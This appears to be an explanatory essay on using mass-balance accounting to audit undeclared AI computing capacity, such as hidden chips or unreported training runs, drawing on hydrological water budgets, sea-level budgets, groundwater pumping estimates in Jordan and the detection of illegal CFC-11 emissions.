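# Auditing AI computing by mass balance: what the hydrologist's water budget can and cannot reveal about undeclared capacity

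## What is a mass balance, and why apply one to AI computing?

A mass balance is an account in which inflow minus outflow must equal the change in storage. Hydrologists keep such accounts for lakes, aquifers and river basins, and when the figures do not add up, they look for what they have mismeasured or missed. The same arithmetic might help show whether a country or company has more AI computing capacity than it declares. Nobody appears to have proposed applying the hydrologists' method to AI by name. The nearest published idea is compute accounting, which compares the computing available in known data centres with the amount that declared work accounts for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses compute accounting as the basis of a scheme for checking treaties.

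### A bathtub with five litres missing

A tap runs into a bathtub at 10 litres a minute, and the drain lets out 6. After ten minutes, 100 litres have come in and 60 have gone out, so the tub should have gained 40 litres. But the change in depth, measured with a ruler, corresponds to a gain of only 35.

The water in the tub at any moment is a reservoir, meaning a stored quantity. The flows through the tap and the drain are fluxes, meaning quantities that move into or out of a reservoir per unit of time. The missing 5 litres are the residual, the amount left when the measured terms of a balance do not cancel. A residual combines measurement errors and missing terms, and the arithmetic alone cannot separate them. Either a crack in the tub or a tap meter that reads 5 litres too high would produce this residual.

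What the shortfall means depends on how accurate the instruments are. If the tap meter, the drain meter and the ruler are each accurate to within half a litre over the ten minutes, their errors can explain at most 1.5 litres, so at least 3.5 litres went somewhere else. If the tap meter alone could be off by 5 litres, the shortfall is not evidence of a leak.

A residual of zero doesn't prove that the tub is watertight either. If the tap meter reads 5 litres low while a crack leaks 5 litres, the two cancel and the residual is still zero.

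The same calculation works with chips instead of litres. If a country starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, makes or imports 40,000 more, and exports or scraps 10,000, it should end the year with 130,000. If inspectors find only 120,000, somebody may have hidden the other 10,000, but they may also still be in crates at a port, or a clerk may have entered one order twice.

### Compute, chip-hours and the H100-equivalent

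Compute means both the calculating capacity that trains and runs AI models and the number of operations that this capacity performs. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. AI models need so many operations that developers rely on AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. Thousands of these chips work together in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

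The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of text or other data. Inference is running the finished model to produce the answers that users see. Many chips can do either, so finding one in a rack does not show what its owner uses it for.

An auditor therefore needs the chip-hour, which is one AI chip available or active for one hour. A thousand chips over a thousand hours (about six weeks) make a million chip-hours. Unlike a count of chips, which measures only what an owner could do, chip-hours give some measure of how much the owner has done. It is only a rough measure, because a busy chip rarely reaches its peak speed and the shortfall varies with the work.

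Chips also differ in speed, which a plain count doesn't show. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are faster. The usual remedy is to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses any AI chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

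The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a convenient unit, but it ignores memory. Running a large model means repeatedly fetching its weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export limits, with weak arithmetic and unusually fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s and counts them as only 224,000 H100e, or roughly 0.15 each. Yet it judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for running models. The unit also misses a smaller difference between the H100 and Nvidia's H200. Both chips use the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, and IFP, an American think tank, attributes the H200's better performance at inference to more and newer memory.

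How much this matters in aggregate became clearer in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, when the index is applied to chip sales, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6.

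None of this stops a balance from closing, because a missing chip shows up in any unit as long as the auditor converts arrivals and stocks at the same rates. But the auditor can misjudge how serious the gap is. A hundred thousand missing H20s would appear as a residual of 15,000 H100e, which looks modest, though by ChinaTalk's judgement they could serve users about as well as 100,000 H100s. An auditor who kept only the converted total would be unable to notice this.

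### Who would want the audit

Export controls are the most immediate reason to apply a mass balance to AI computing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and whether the restrictions work depends partly on how many chips China has anyway. ChinaTalk complains that without a credible number, judgements about the controls are based on hunches. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

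A government might also want to check reports from companies within its borders. Several governments impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a developer could escape those duties by understating the amount or not reporting the training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one arrangement under discussion, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing would check for the notice before granting access. The Board adds that outside checks are still needed alongside self-reporting. A mass balance could be one such check, since a large unreported training run still occupies chips for weeks or months.

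States that wanted to limit AI development by agreement would have the hardest problem, because each would have to trust a rival's figures. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from restraint but neither dares to hold back without knowing that the other is doing so. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could change this.

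All three audits would follow chips, though AI development uses many other inputs. Baker and colleagues compare the candidates by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips do well on both counts. Electricity leaves large physical traces, but nearly everything else uses it too. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Water is among the worst choices, even though the accounting method comes from hydrology. Evaporative cooling consumes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, but a data centre can use electric chillers instead and need hardly any.

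### What might be undeclared

An owner could hide chips in a secret data centre, in an unlisted part of a known one, or in small groups across many sites. The relevant account for hidden chips is the one with 130,000 chips expected and 120,000 found.

An owner might also register every chip but hide what the chips do. In that case the account is kept in chip-hours. If a data centre had a million chip-hours available over six weeks and its declared work used 800,000, the residual is 200,000. Idle machines, repairs, abandoned experiments or an unreported training run could account for it.

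A model that took a large data centre months to train can leave it as a file without changing the number of chips or the record of their working hours. Baker and colleagues ask for declarations of models and data, but they try to account in full only for the use of chips. A balance for the data itself would extend their idea, and it would have to count bytes crossing a network.

Which account an auditor needs depends on the rule. A cap on how much computing power a state may own requires only a count of chips, as Baker and colleagues point out, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips are doing. A rule about what kinds of model a company may train also requires the chip-hours. A clean result in one account is weak evidence that the others are clean. Someone planning a violation will choose whichever check is least likely to catch it, or spread the violation across all the accounts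 so that each shortfall is small even when the total is large.

### When a residual means something

An unexplained remainder in any of these accounts is informative only if the quantity is conserved, the boundary is right and the errors are small.

Conservation means that nothing inside the account creates or destroys the quantity without leaving a record. Water in a bathtub meets this condition closely enough. Chips look promising because installed chips do not produce more chips, although some fail and are scrapped. Files are harder to account for, because sending a copy abroad is an outflow that leaves the original in place and the stock undiminished.

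The system boundary determines what counts as inside the balance and what counts as crossing it. Somebody who scoops water from the tub into a bucket has removed it from the tub but not from the bathroom. For chips, the choice of boundary can determine whether a residual appears. If smugglers bring chips into a country without a customs record and the new owner leaves them off the register, the chips are missing from both the inflow and the stock, so the national account balances even though they are in the country. If the boundary is moved back to the factory, the same chips show up as produced but not recorded as arriving anywhere. Such an account is more feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's figure. Renting also complicates the choice of boundary. Of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk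 estimates China can use, more than a third are in other countries, and Chinese firms reach them over a network. An account drawn at the Chinese border would leave them out. An account of everything Chinese firms can use would need the records of foreign cloud companies, and when ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones what share of their computing serves firms based in China, none would say.

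The errors in a mass balance must be small compared with the undeclared capacity the auditor hopes to find. A 1 per cent error in a count of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, while Baker and colleagues call a cluster large-scale once it has the computing power of thousands. Dates also matter because the stock is growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so a delay of a few months between delivery and installation can look like a great many missing chips. Hydrologists also have bad gauges and late readings, but an auditor of AI computing may be deliberately misled as well. The owner of an undeclared data centre may well supply some of the auditor's figures, and can choose them so that the account balances.

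## How do hydrologists close a water budget?

Hydrologists usually draw up a water budget for a river basin, the area of land that drains to a single point on a river. Rain and snow bring water in. Some of it returns to the air, some leaves down the river, and the rest adds to the basin's snow, soil moisture, lakes and groundwater. The account is:

precipitation − evapotranspiration − streamflow − change in storage = residual

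Evapotranspiration covers evaporation from soil and open water, plus the water that plants take up through their roots and release from their leaves. Hydrologists express every term as a depth, as if the water lay evenly over the whole basin. One millimetre over a square kilometre is 1,000 cubic metres.

The budget closes when measurement error can explain the whole residual. The US Geological Survey (USGS) warns that a water budget is simple in concept but difficult to determine accurately. The budget also has to include the water moved by wells, canals and irrigation. USGS's *Natural and managed components of the water-budget from 2008–2012*, a data set for 43 watersheds in the south-eastern United States, includes human water use as an essential component because a budget of natural flows alone leaves a larger residual.

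### Measuring the four terms

Rain gauges undercount precipitation because wind carries some of the rain, and more of the snow, past their openings. Hydrologists have long known about this undercatch, but they struggle to remove it even with corrections, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Achieving water budget closure through physical hydrological process modelling*. Estimating how much fell between the gauges is a bigger problem. According to Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A novel method for correcting water budget components and reducing their uncertainties*, the error in these estimates is small when a broad weather front crosses a region but can be large when rain comes from scattered local storms. People also tend to put gauges where they can easily reach them. Satellites cover the gaps, but they too measure rain from fronts well and other kinds of rain poorly.

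No instrument measures evapotranspiration over a whole basin. A flux tower, a mast carrying fast wind and humidity sensors, measures the vapour rising from the few hundred metres of land around it. Because towers are scarce, hydrologists rely on models that estimate evapotranspiration from sunlight, air temperature and soil moisture.

Streamflow is the easiest term to measure. A stream gauge records the height of the water, and hydrologists convert height to flow with a rating curve, which they build from occasional direct measurements of flow and must keep up to date. The gauge misses water that leaves the basin underground. Groundwater can cross beneath the ridges that separate basins on the surface, so the mapped boundary can be wrong for part of the water.

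Hydrologists often measure changes in storage through their effect on gravity. A pair of satellites called GRACE did this from 2002 to 2017, and a second pair, GRACE-FO, has done it since 2018. Extra mass below pulls on the leading satellite slightly before the following one, which changes the distance between them, and scientists use those changes to map where water has accumulated. The method detects water at any depth, but only at coarse resolution. According to Zheng and colleagues, the estimates become very uncertain for areas smaller than about 63,000 square kilometres. Most of the basins they wanted to study were smaller than that, so they added up snow and four layers of soil moisture instead, which leaves out deeper groundwater.

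Hydrologists can now choose among several data sets for most of these terms, but they are less independent than their number suggests. Luo and colleagues used four for precipitation. One comes directly from rain gauges, and the other three were corrected against gauge records. If the gauges in a mountain range all read low, the four data sets could agree and still be wrong. An auditor of AI chips would have the same problem if a customs entry and a company's register both came from one invoice.

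### How the errors add up

Winter's 1981 review of methods for lake water budgets in the United States gives the classic figures for measurement error. Errors in precipitation could reach 75 per cent for a single storm and were commonly 15 to 30 per cent for short-term averages, but fell to about 5 per cent or less over a year. The best method for estimating evaporation, which calculates how much of the incoming heat went into vaporising water, was accurate to within 10 to 15 per cent. Streamflow estimates were often accurate to within 5 per cent at good sites but were considerably worse at bad ones.

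These figures may understate the error in a basin budget, since evaporation from a lake is simpler to estimate than evapotranspiration from a forested valley. A more recent review by Levin, Briggs and colleagues (2023), *Uncertainties in measuring and estimating water‐budget components*, found that point measurements are generally more certain than the area-wide estimates a budget needs. Water below ground has the poorest data and the highest uncertainty. Many published estimates include no statement of error.

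Suppose a basin receives 1,000 mm of precipitation in a year, with a standard error (the typical size of the error, written σ) of 50 mm. Evapotranspiration removes 600 ± 60 mm and the river carries off 350 ± 18 mm. The estimated change in storage is 0 ± 20 mm. The residual is 1,000 − 600 − 350 − 0 = 50 mm, so 5 per cent of the precipitation is unaccounted for.

To find the error in that residual, hydrologists square the separate errors, add the squares and take the square root:

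σ = √(50² + 60² + 18² + 20²) ≈ 83 mm

Hydrologists add the squares of the four errors and take the square root, because independent errors partly cancel. Adding the errors directly would give 148 mm, which would be right only if every instrument erred in the direction that made the residual worse.

A residual of 50 mm with a standard error of 83 mm does not show whether any water is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a basin with no missing water would show a residual at least this large, in either direction, more than half the time. The measurements are also compatible with a real loss of 150 mm.

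By the same formula, a perfect stream gauge would reduce the standard error only from 83 to 81 mm, because streamflow was already the best-measured flow. Halving the error in evapotranspiration would reduce it to 64 mm. Improving records that are already good is therefore mostly wasted effort, even though it may be easiest.

Averaging over more years can also help. Over ten years, errors that vary at random from year to year shrink in the average by a factor of about three, to 26 mm, so a steady residual of 50 mm would be nearly two standard errors from zero. Changes in storage also tend to matter less over several years. But averaging does not reduce an error that repeats every year, such as wind carrying 5 per cent of the rain past the gauges. In this example, the basin would actually have received about 1,050 mm a year, and the missing water would be 100 mm rather than 50.

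Repeated errors can produce physically absurd budgets. Zheng and colleagues used a standard collection of American basins in which some rivers appear to carry away more water than fell as rain and snow. Presumably the gauges missed some precipitation, or groundwater flowed in from neighboring basins.

### Getting a term by subtraction

Hydrologists often have no measurement of one term, typically groundwater, and calculate it as the amount that makes the budget balance. In the basin above, they would record 50 mm of groundwater outflow. The budget would then close exactly, as it would have if the residual had been 5 mm or 300 mm. The groundwater figure also includes the errors in every other term, so its standard error is 83 mm and even the direction of the flow is uncertain.

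Winter found that most of the lake studies he examined had obtained at least one term in this way. He then compared several lake budgets in which the residual consisted only of measurement error. In some cases, treating that residual as groundwater would have produced an error of more than 100 per cent relative to separate groundwater estimates. In *Water Budgets for Coeur d'Alene Lake, Idaho, Water Years 2000–2005*, USGS instead leaves unmeasured flows, such as water moving between the lake and its banks, in the residual.

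The habit of calculating terms by subtraction has gone furthest in the study of sediment, the sand, gravel and mud that rivers move. A sediment budget compares the material eroded from hillsides and banks with what the river carries out and what settles along the way. Kondolf and Matthews (1991), in *Unmeasured Residuals in Sediment Budgets*, found studies in which terms obtained by subtraction made up as much as 94 per cent of the total. Such budgets may balance only because the subtracted term hides the errors. Where researchers had quantified every term, the imbalance was as high as 104 per cent of the sediment leaving the basin.

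Twenty years later, Parsons (2011) complained in *How useful are catchment sediment budgets?* that many budgets still relied on assumed closure to fill in unmeasured terms, so their errors often remained hidden and unquantified. According to *Closure of sediment budgets*, a study of gravel movement during a controlled flood on the Provo River in Utah, even budgets with a measurement for every term are often indeterminate, because the errors are too large to show whether the river gained or lost material.

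Kondolf and Matthews still think such a budget is worth drawing up, because researchers have to list the sources of sediment and the routes it takes. They ask only that researchers label every term they calculated by subtraction and, where possible, estimate the error in the others.

An auditor who finds 200,000 of a data centre's million chip-hours unexplained might be similarly tempted to enter them as idle time and repairs. If nobody measured the idle time or the repairs, the account would balance no matter what the machines were doing.

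### Missing water in the Sierra Nevada

A residual is more useful when hydrologists can compare budgets for different areas. In California's Sierra Nevada, budgets for whole river basins closed to within 10 per cent of precipitation, but in the headwaters up to a quarter of the precipitation was unaccounted for. The contrast suggested that water was stored deeper than the measurements reached.

Deep storage would explain both results. Water that sinks into the rock high in the mountains disappears from the budget of a small headwater catchment. If it returns to the river further down, it is still within the larger basin, so that basin's budget can close. A general instrument fault explains the results less well, because rain gauges that read too high everywhere should have left water missing from the large basins too.

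The pattern suggests deep storage but doesn't prove it. Steep, snowy headwaters are among the hardest places to measure precipitation, so a local error could account for some of the shortfall. Boreholes could test for deep storage, which more precise arithmetic could not do.

Other highlands have similar problems. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gordon and colleagues that used 114 highland catchments to test the usual assumption that precipitation, evapotranspiration, streamflow and storage make up the whole budget. The assumption failed in 75 to 100 per cent of the catchments, depending on the data. The researchers added a term for groundwater that flows between basins and kept a separate term for error.

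### The gap in the sea-level budget

The oceans allow a stricter test than a river basin, because scientists measure every main term separately rather than calculating one by subtraction. Sea level rises when water arrives from the land and when water in the ocean warms and expands. Radar satellites measure the total rise, and the GRACE satellites measure the added mass. Argo, a network of a few thousand drifting floats, records temperature and salinity down to 2,000 metres, and scientists use these readings to calculate the expansion.

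For about a decade the three agreed. *Revisiting Sea-level and global water budgets for the period 1993-2022* (Blazquez, Meyssignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that the residual stayed below 0.3 mm a year up to 2015, less than a tenth of the rise. Between 2015 and 2022, measured sea level rose 1.00 ± 0.57 mm a year faster than the sum of its known causes.

Researchers first suspected the instruments. In 2021, *Contributions of altimetry and Argo to non‐closure* traced about 40 per cent of the gap to faulty salinity readings from Argo floats. Saltier water is denser, so a drifting salinity sensor distorts the calculated volume of the ocean. But actual changes in salinity have almost no effect on global average sea level, so the researchers could leave out the salinity readings and calculate the expansion from temperature alone, and the gap shrank.

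A second fault was in Jason-3, a radar satellite launched in 2016. Water vapour delays the radar pulse, so the satellite carries a radiometer to measure the vapour and correct the measured sea height. *Revisiting the global mean ocean mass budget over 2005–2020* (Barnoud, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2023) compared Jason-3's corrections with those from two other satellites and with stable long-term records of water vapour. The Jason-3 correction had dropped by almost 3 mm, mostly in the first two years, which made the sea appear to rise too fast. Correcting this error narrowed the gap, but a significant part remained.

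The evidence for both faults is strong because it does not depend on the budget. Jason-3's measurements differed from those of other satellites, and the salinity products differed from one another. If the researchers had adjusted Jason-3's data only because the change reduced the residual, they would have learned very little about the satellite.

Researchers agree less about the rest of the gap. Barnoud and colleagues suspect the Argo temperature data and the models that estimate how much water is stored on land, and think the gravity satellites are unlikely to be the only cause. Blazquez and colleagues suspect the gravity satellites, because the budget stopped closing around the time GRACE-FO replaced GRACE. A third explanation is that the instruments are accurate but the budget is missing a term. Cazenave, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of increased deep ocean warming from a sea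 level budget approach*, argue that water below 2,000 metres, where ordinary Argo floats don't reach, has been warming and expanding. They estimate that this raised sea level by 0.4 ± 0.15 mm a year from 2005 to 2022, which is almost enough to close the budget.

One way to choose between such explanations is to see where the residual is largest. In *Contrasting Discrepancy in the Sea Level Budget*, Mu, Church and colleagues (2024) drew up a separate budget for each ocean basin for 2016 to 2020 and found a gap of 5.72 ± 0.98 mm a year in the North Atlantic, with smaller gaps elsewhere. This fits the deep-warming explanation, because Cazenave and colleagues name the north-western Atlantic as one of the places where heat has reached the depths. But slow movements of the solid Earth may also be contaminating the gravity measurements there, according to another recent proposal that Blazquez and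 colleagues discuss.

The timing of the residual depends on how Blazquez and colleagues estimate the ocean's added mass. When they use the gravity satellites, the residual grows steadily after 2015. When they instead add up melting ice, water on land and vapour in the air, it jumps by almost 10 mm between 2015 and 2016 and then levels off. Slow warming of the deep ocean could hardly cause such a jump. The researchers suspect that the land-water models missed an unusually large transfer of water between land and sea during the strong El Niño of those years. The residual may well have several causes.

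The most direct test of the deep-warming explanation is to measure temperatures in the deep ocean. *Understanding Full-Depth Steric Sea Level Change in the Southwest Pacific Basin* reports such measurements from floats in one region. Between 2014 and 2023, water below 2,000 metres was warmer than its long-term average, and its expansion had added about 8 mm to the local sea level. But the trend during those years was 1.3 ± 1.6 mm a decade, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and measurements from one region cannot confirm or refute a global figure.

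The gap may also be smaller than it first appeared. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances* (2026) reports that, with better data processing and bias corrections, the budget closes to within 0.18 mm a year for 2005 to 2023. Blazquez and colleagues find a residual of 0.52 ± 0.36 mm a year for 2004 to 2022. The lower end of their range is 0.16, so the two results may be compatible.

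### Spreading the residual around

Many researchers who use water data need figures that balance, so they force a balance by treating the residual as error in the measured terms and dividing it among them. The least certain term usually gets the largest share. This reasoning is sound up to a point, since the true values must balance.

In a common version, each term absorbs a share of the residual in proportion to the square of its standard error. Applied to the basin with 50 mm missing, it gives these figures:

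| Term | Measured (mm) | Standard error (mm) | After forced closure (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 1,000 | 50 | 981.7 |
| Evapotranspiration | 600 | 60 | 626.4 |
| Streamflow | 350 | 18 | 352.4 |
| Change in storage | 0 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Residual | 50 | 83 | 0 |

Each term has moved by less than half its standard error, so the corrections all look harmless. If measurement error caused the residual, the new figures are probably better than the old ones. But if 50 mm of groundwater left the basin, the method has made correct measurements wrong. Evapotranspiration is now 26 mm too high and precipitation 18 mm too low, and the last column gives no sign of missing water. The figures even look more reliable, because the calculated standard error of evapotranspiration falls from 60 to 41 mm.

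Luo and colleagues tested four methods of this kind on monthly data from 84 basins around the world. They object that a residual also contains unmeasured flows, such as groundwater crossing the boundary, glacier melt, irrigation and transfers between basins, so spreading all of it over the measured terms can damage good data. The clearest sign is negative rainfall, which appears when the correction in a dry month exceeds the rain that fell. The methods produced impossible negative values in up to 10 per cent of months for some terms, though usually in fewer than 5 per cent.

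Their alternative is to redistribute only part of the residual. They choose the share that jointly minimises the error redistribution adds to the terms and the error left in the budget. Outside cold regions, the best share for most basins was between 40 and 90 per cent. Compared with existing methods, this cut the typical error in precipitation by 29.5 per cent and in streamflow by 69 per cent. Streamflow probably improved so much because it was the best-measured term, so a forced correction could distort it the most.

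Partial closure still does not identify the remainder. A remainder of 30 per cent might be groundwater, or it might be the value at which the errors happened to reach a minimum. A reviewer of the paper, quoted in *Response to Review* (2025), objected that it concentrated on numerical techniques and made little effort to interpret the results as hydrology. Luo and colleagues accepted the point and revised the text.

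Zheng and colleagues try to split the residual into an inconsistency part, caused by data sets that contradict one another, and an omission part, caused by something missing from the equation. They use a model that follows water through soil, snow and streams, so a correction to rainfall also changes the estimates for those. In 475 American basins, inconsistency made up most of the residual, and their corrections reduced the total residual by 49 per cent on average. However, they had chosen basins that a hydrological model could already simulate reliably. Basins with large unknown flows are presumably harder to simulate, so the sample may understate how often the equation omits something.

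Forced closure is more useful as a diagnostic. Blazquez and colleagues apply it to the sea-level budget and check how far each term moves. To close the budget for 2004 to 2022, the method barely changed the total rise or the expansion, but it raised the ocean's added mass from 2.02 ± 0.28 to 2.55 ± 0.17 mm a year. This is part of their reason for suspecting the gravity satellites. The method adjusts a term more readily when its stated error is large, so, as they stress, the inference depends heavily on describing those errors correctly. The method also cannot account for a term missing from the budget. If Cazenave and colleagues are right about the deep ocean, the method has counted its expansion as extra water and attached a smaller error to the result.

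A water manager who is confident that the list of terms is complete has good reason to force closure to get the best figure for each term, but someone looking for an unlisted term does not, because the residual is the only trace such a term leaves. In the chip account with 130,000 expected and 120,000 found, an auditor could trim the import figure, raise the number scrapped and allow for some miscounting until the gap of 10,000 disappeared. Each change might be well within the error of the records. An auditor who makes such corrections should keep the original figures and residual beside them.

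## Has a mass balance ever exposed something being hidden?

Mass balances have exposed hidden activity at least twice. Hydrologists in Jordan used one to show that farmers were pumping far more groundwater than was officially recorded, and atmospheric chemists used one to detect illegal production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. Nuclear inspectors use the same method to look for stolen or diverted plutonium, but at a large plant, enough for several bombs could disappear within the measurement error.

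### Wells without meters

Two decades ago, California landowners did not have to measure or report the groundwater they pumped, except where a court had settled the rights to a basin. Ruud, Harter and Naugle (2004), in *Estimation of groundwater pumping as closure to the water balance*, estimated the amount pumped across 2,300 square kilometres of the San Joaquin Valley, most of it farmland. They divided the area into 9,611 fields and other plots. For each plot and month, they estimated how much water the crop needed, allowed for inefficient irrigation, and subtracted what the soil held and the canals delivered. They attributed the remainder to wells.

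Over the whole area, this averaged 522 million cubic metres a year between 1970 and 1999, nearly as much as the rainfall. It ranged from 266 million in 1978, a wet year, to 768 million in 1990, during a drought. Ruud and colleagues put the error at around 10 per cent. Setting every uncertain assumption to the extreme that gave the least pumping lowered the estimate by 15 per cent, and the opposite extremes raised it by 28 per cent.

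A term obtained by subtraction needs an outside check, and well levels provided one. Hydrologists can convert a change in the water table into a volume if they know how much water the ground releases as it drains. Over the thirty years, the balance's estimate of the aquifer's gain or loss was within 25 cm of the estimate from the wells, a difference of less than 1 cm a year. The yearly estimates agreed less well. On average, the changes calculated from the balance were only 62 per cent as large as those calculated from the wells, possibly because the researchers had the wrong values for how much water the ground releases.

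The check against well levels supports the estimate of net water use but hardly tests the total pumped, because pumped water that crops do not use sinks back into the aquifer. A farmer who pumps 100 units, 25 of which sink back, lowers the water table exactly as much as one who pumps 150, 75 of which sink back.

Nobody in the San Joaquin Valley was breaking a rule by not reporting their pumping. A balance can expose concealment only if it contradicts a declared figure. Jordan has declared figures, in a national database of wells and the amounts they pump. *Estimation of unrecorded groundwater abstractions in Jordan through regional groundwater modelling* (Gropius, Dahabiyeh and colleagues, 2022) tested those records with a computer model that divides the rock under Jordan and southernmost Syria into about 250,000 blocks and keeps a water balance for each. With the recorded pumping, the model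 followed the earlier decline in water levels reasonably well but could not reproduce a much steeper decline after about 2010. In one monitoring well, the level dropped by around 30 metres between 1988 and 2012 and by another 20 metres in the next three years.

This residual alone did not prove that anybody was pumping illegally. The researchers might have overestimated how much rain reaches the aquifers, or how much water the rock releases. They also assumed that nobody pumped outside Jordan, because they had no data on pumping there. The well where the water level dropped by 20 metres taps an aquifer that gets most of its water from a mountain in Syria, so Syrian wells could account for some of the loss.

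The case for unrecorded pumping rests on satellite images. An earlier study had used them to map Jordan's irrigated crops and estimated that those crops needed 448.5 million cubic metres of water a year, while the database recorded 256.9 million for irrigation. When Gropius and colleagues put the larger figure into their model, the calculated water levels came closer to the measured ones. Crops in Ma'an needed about 30 per cent more water than the records showed, and crops in Ajloun needed nearly eight times the recorded amount.

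Some of the hidden water came from wells the government already knew about. According to The Jordan Times' *Satellite remote sensing uncovers violations on underground water resources*, ministry surveys had found 21,000 dunums (2,100 hectares) of irrigated crops in the district of Ramtha, but satellite images showed 51,000. The water minister put pumping from licensed wells there at 36 million cubic metres a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 million. A registered data centre running undeclared work would be a similar problem. On water sales, Nature Asia reports an estimate by Christian Klassert and colleagues that tanker lorries in Jordan's cities sell 10.7 times the amount in official records.

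The size of Jordan's gap is less certain than its existence. The crop figures are several years older than the pumping records, which date from 2017, and broken meters may explain part of the difference. Farmers also don't always give crops as much water as the crops could use. *Groundwater Use Can Be Accurately Monitored With Satellites Using OpenET*, from the Nevada research institute DRI, describes a comparison with water meters in Diamond Valley, where the usual assumptions about crop water use were far too high. Satellite estimates of the water that crops actually consumed were more accurate, differing from the meters by 7 per cent in Diamond Valley and by 17 per cent in Harney Basin, Oregon.

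Researchers can make such comparisons only where somebody already measures the pumping. *Estimating groundwater pumping for irrigation* (2023) used Kansas's unusually good withdrawal records to test four methods. *Estimating groundwater withdrawals in areas of intensive agricultural pumping in central Spain* (Martínez Santos and Martínez Alfaro, 2010) had to judge its balance against official estimates instead. If farmers had concealed wells from officials, a correct balance could have looked wrong.

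### A banned gas in the open air

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 widely in refrigeration and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas stays in the atmosphere for decades until it breaks down in the stratosphere, which makes its balance unusually simple:

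emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed

A rough calculation for 2015 shows how this works. The atmosphere held about 5,500 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). If the gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, about 95 gigagrams break down each year. But the stock was shrinking by only 25 to 30 gigagrams a year, so new emissions must have replaced nearly 70 gigagrams a year.

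Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, did this more carefully, with air from 12 remote sites. They estimated emissions of 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 for 2014 to 2016. Annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams when they should have been falling, since only old foam and equipment remained to leak.

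The best estimate of CFC-11's lifetime is 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the calculated emissions by tens of gigagrams. But the error repeats every year, so most of it cancels when researchers compare one period with another, and the lifetime adds only about 1.5 gigagrams to the uncertainty in the rise.

An earlier warning came after 2002, when the decline in CFC-11 should have accelerated as the amount left in old foam dwindled. Instead, the rate of decline stayed steady for a decade. That could have meant undeclared production, or that the forecasts were wrong about foam. The sudden slowdown after 2012 was much harder to explain as a forecasting error.

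The evidence counted against old foam, the obvious innocent explanation. Buildings and equipment held an estimated 1,420 gigagrams of CFC-11 in 2008, more than enough to supply the measured emissions, but the share leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

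Changes in the winds were harder to rule out. CFC-11 breaks down mainly in the stratosphere, so a change in how air circulates between there and the ground can make the stations record more of the gas even if emissions haven't risen. Simulations using real weather suggested that this could account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and the simulations produced an increase in that difference only when emissions rose. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to carry more of other industrial gases, and the researchers traced this air to eastern Asia.

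The global balance could not locate the factories, so in a 2019 study Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The concentration at a station jumps when the wind blows from a place emitting the gas, and a weather model can reconstruct the air's path. They attributed 40 to 60 per cent or more of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The agency, a campaign group, had investigated Chinese foam makers in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11.

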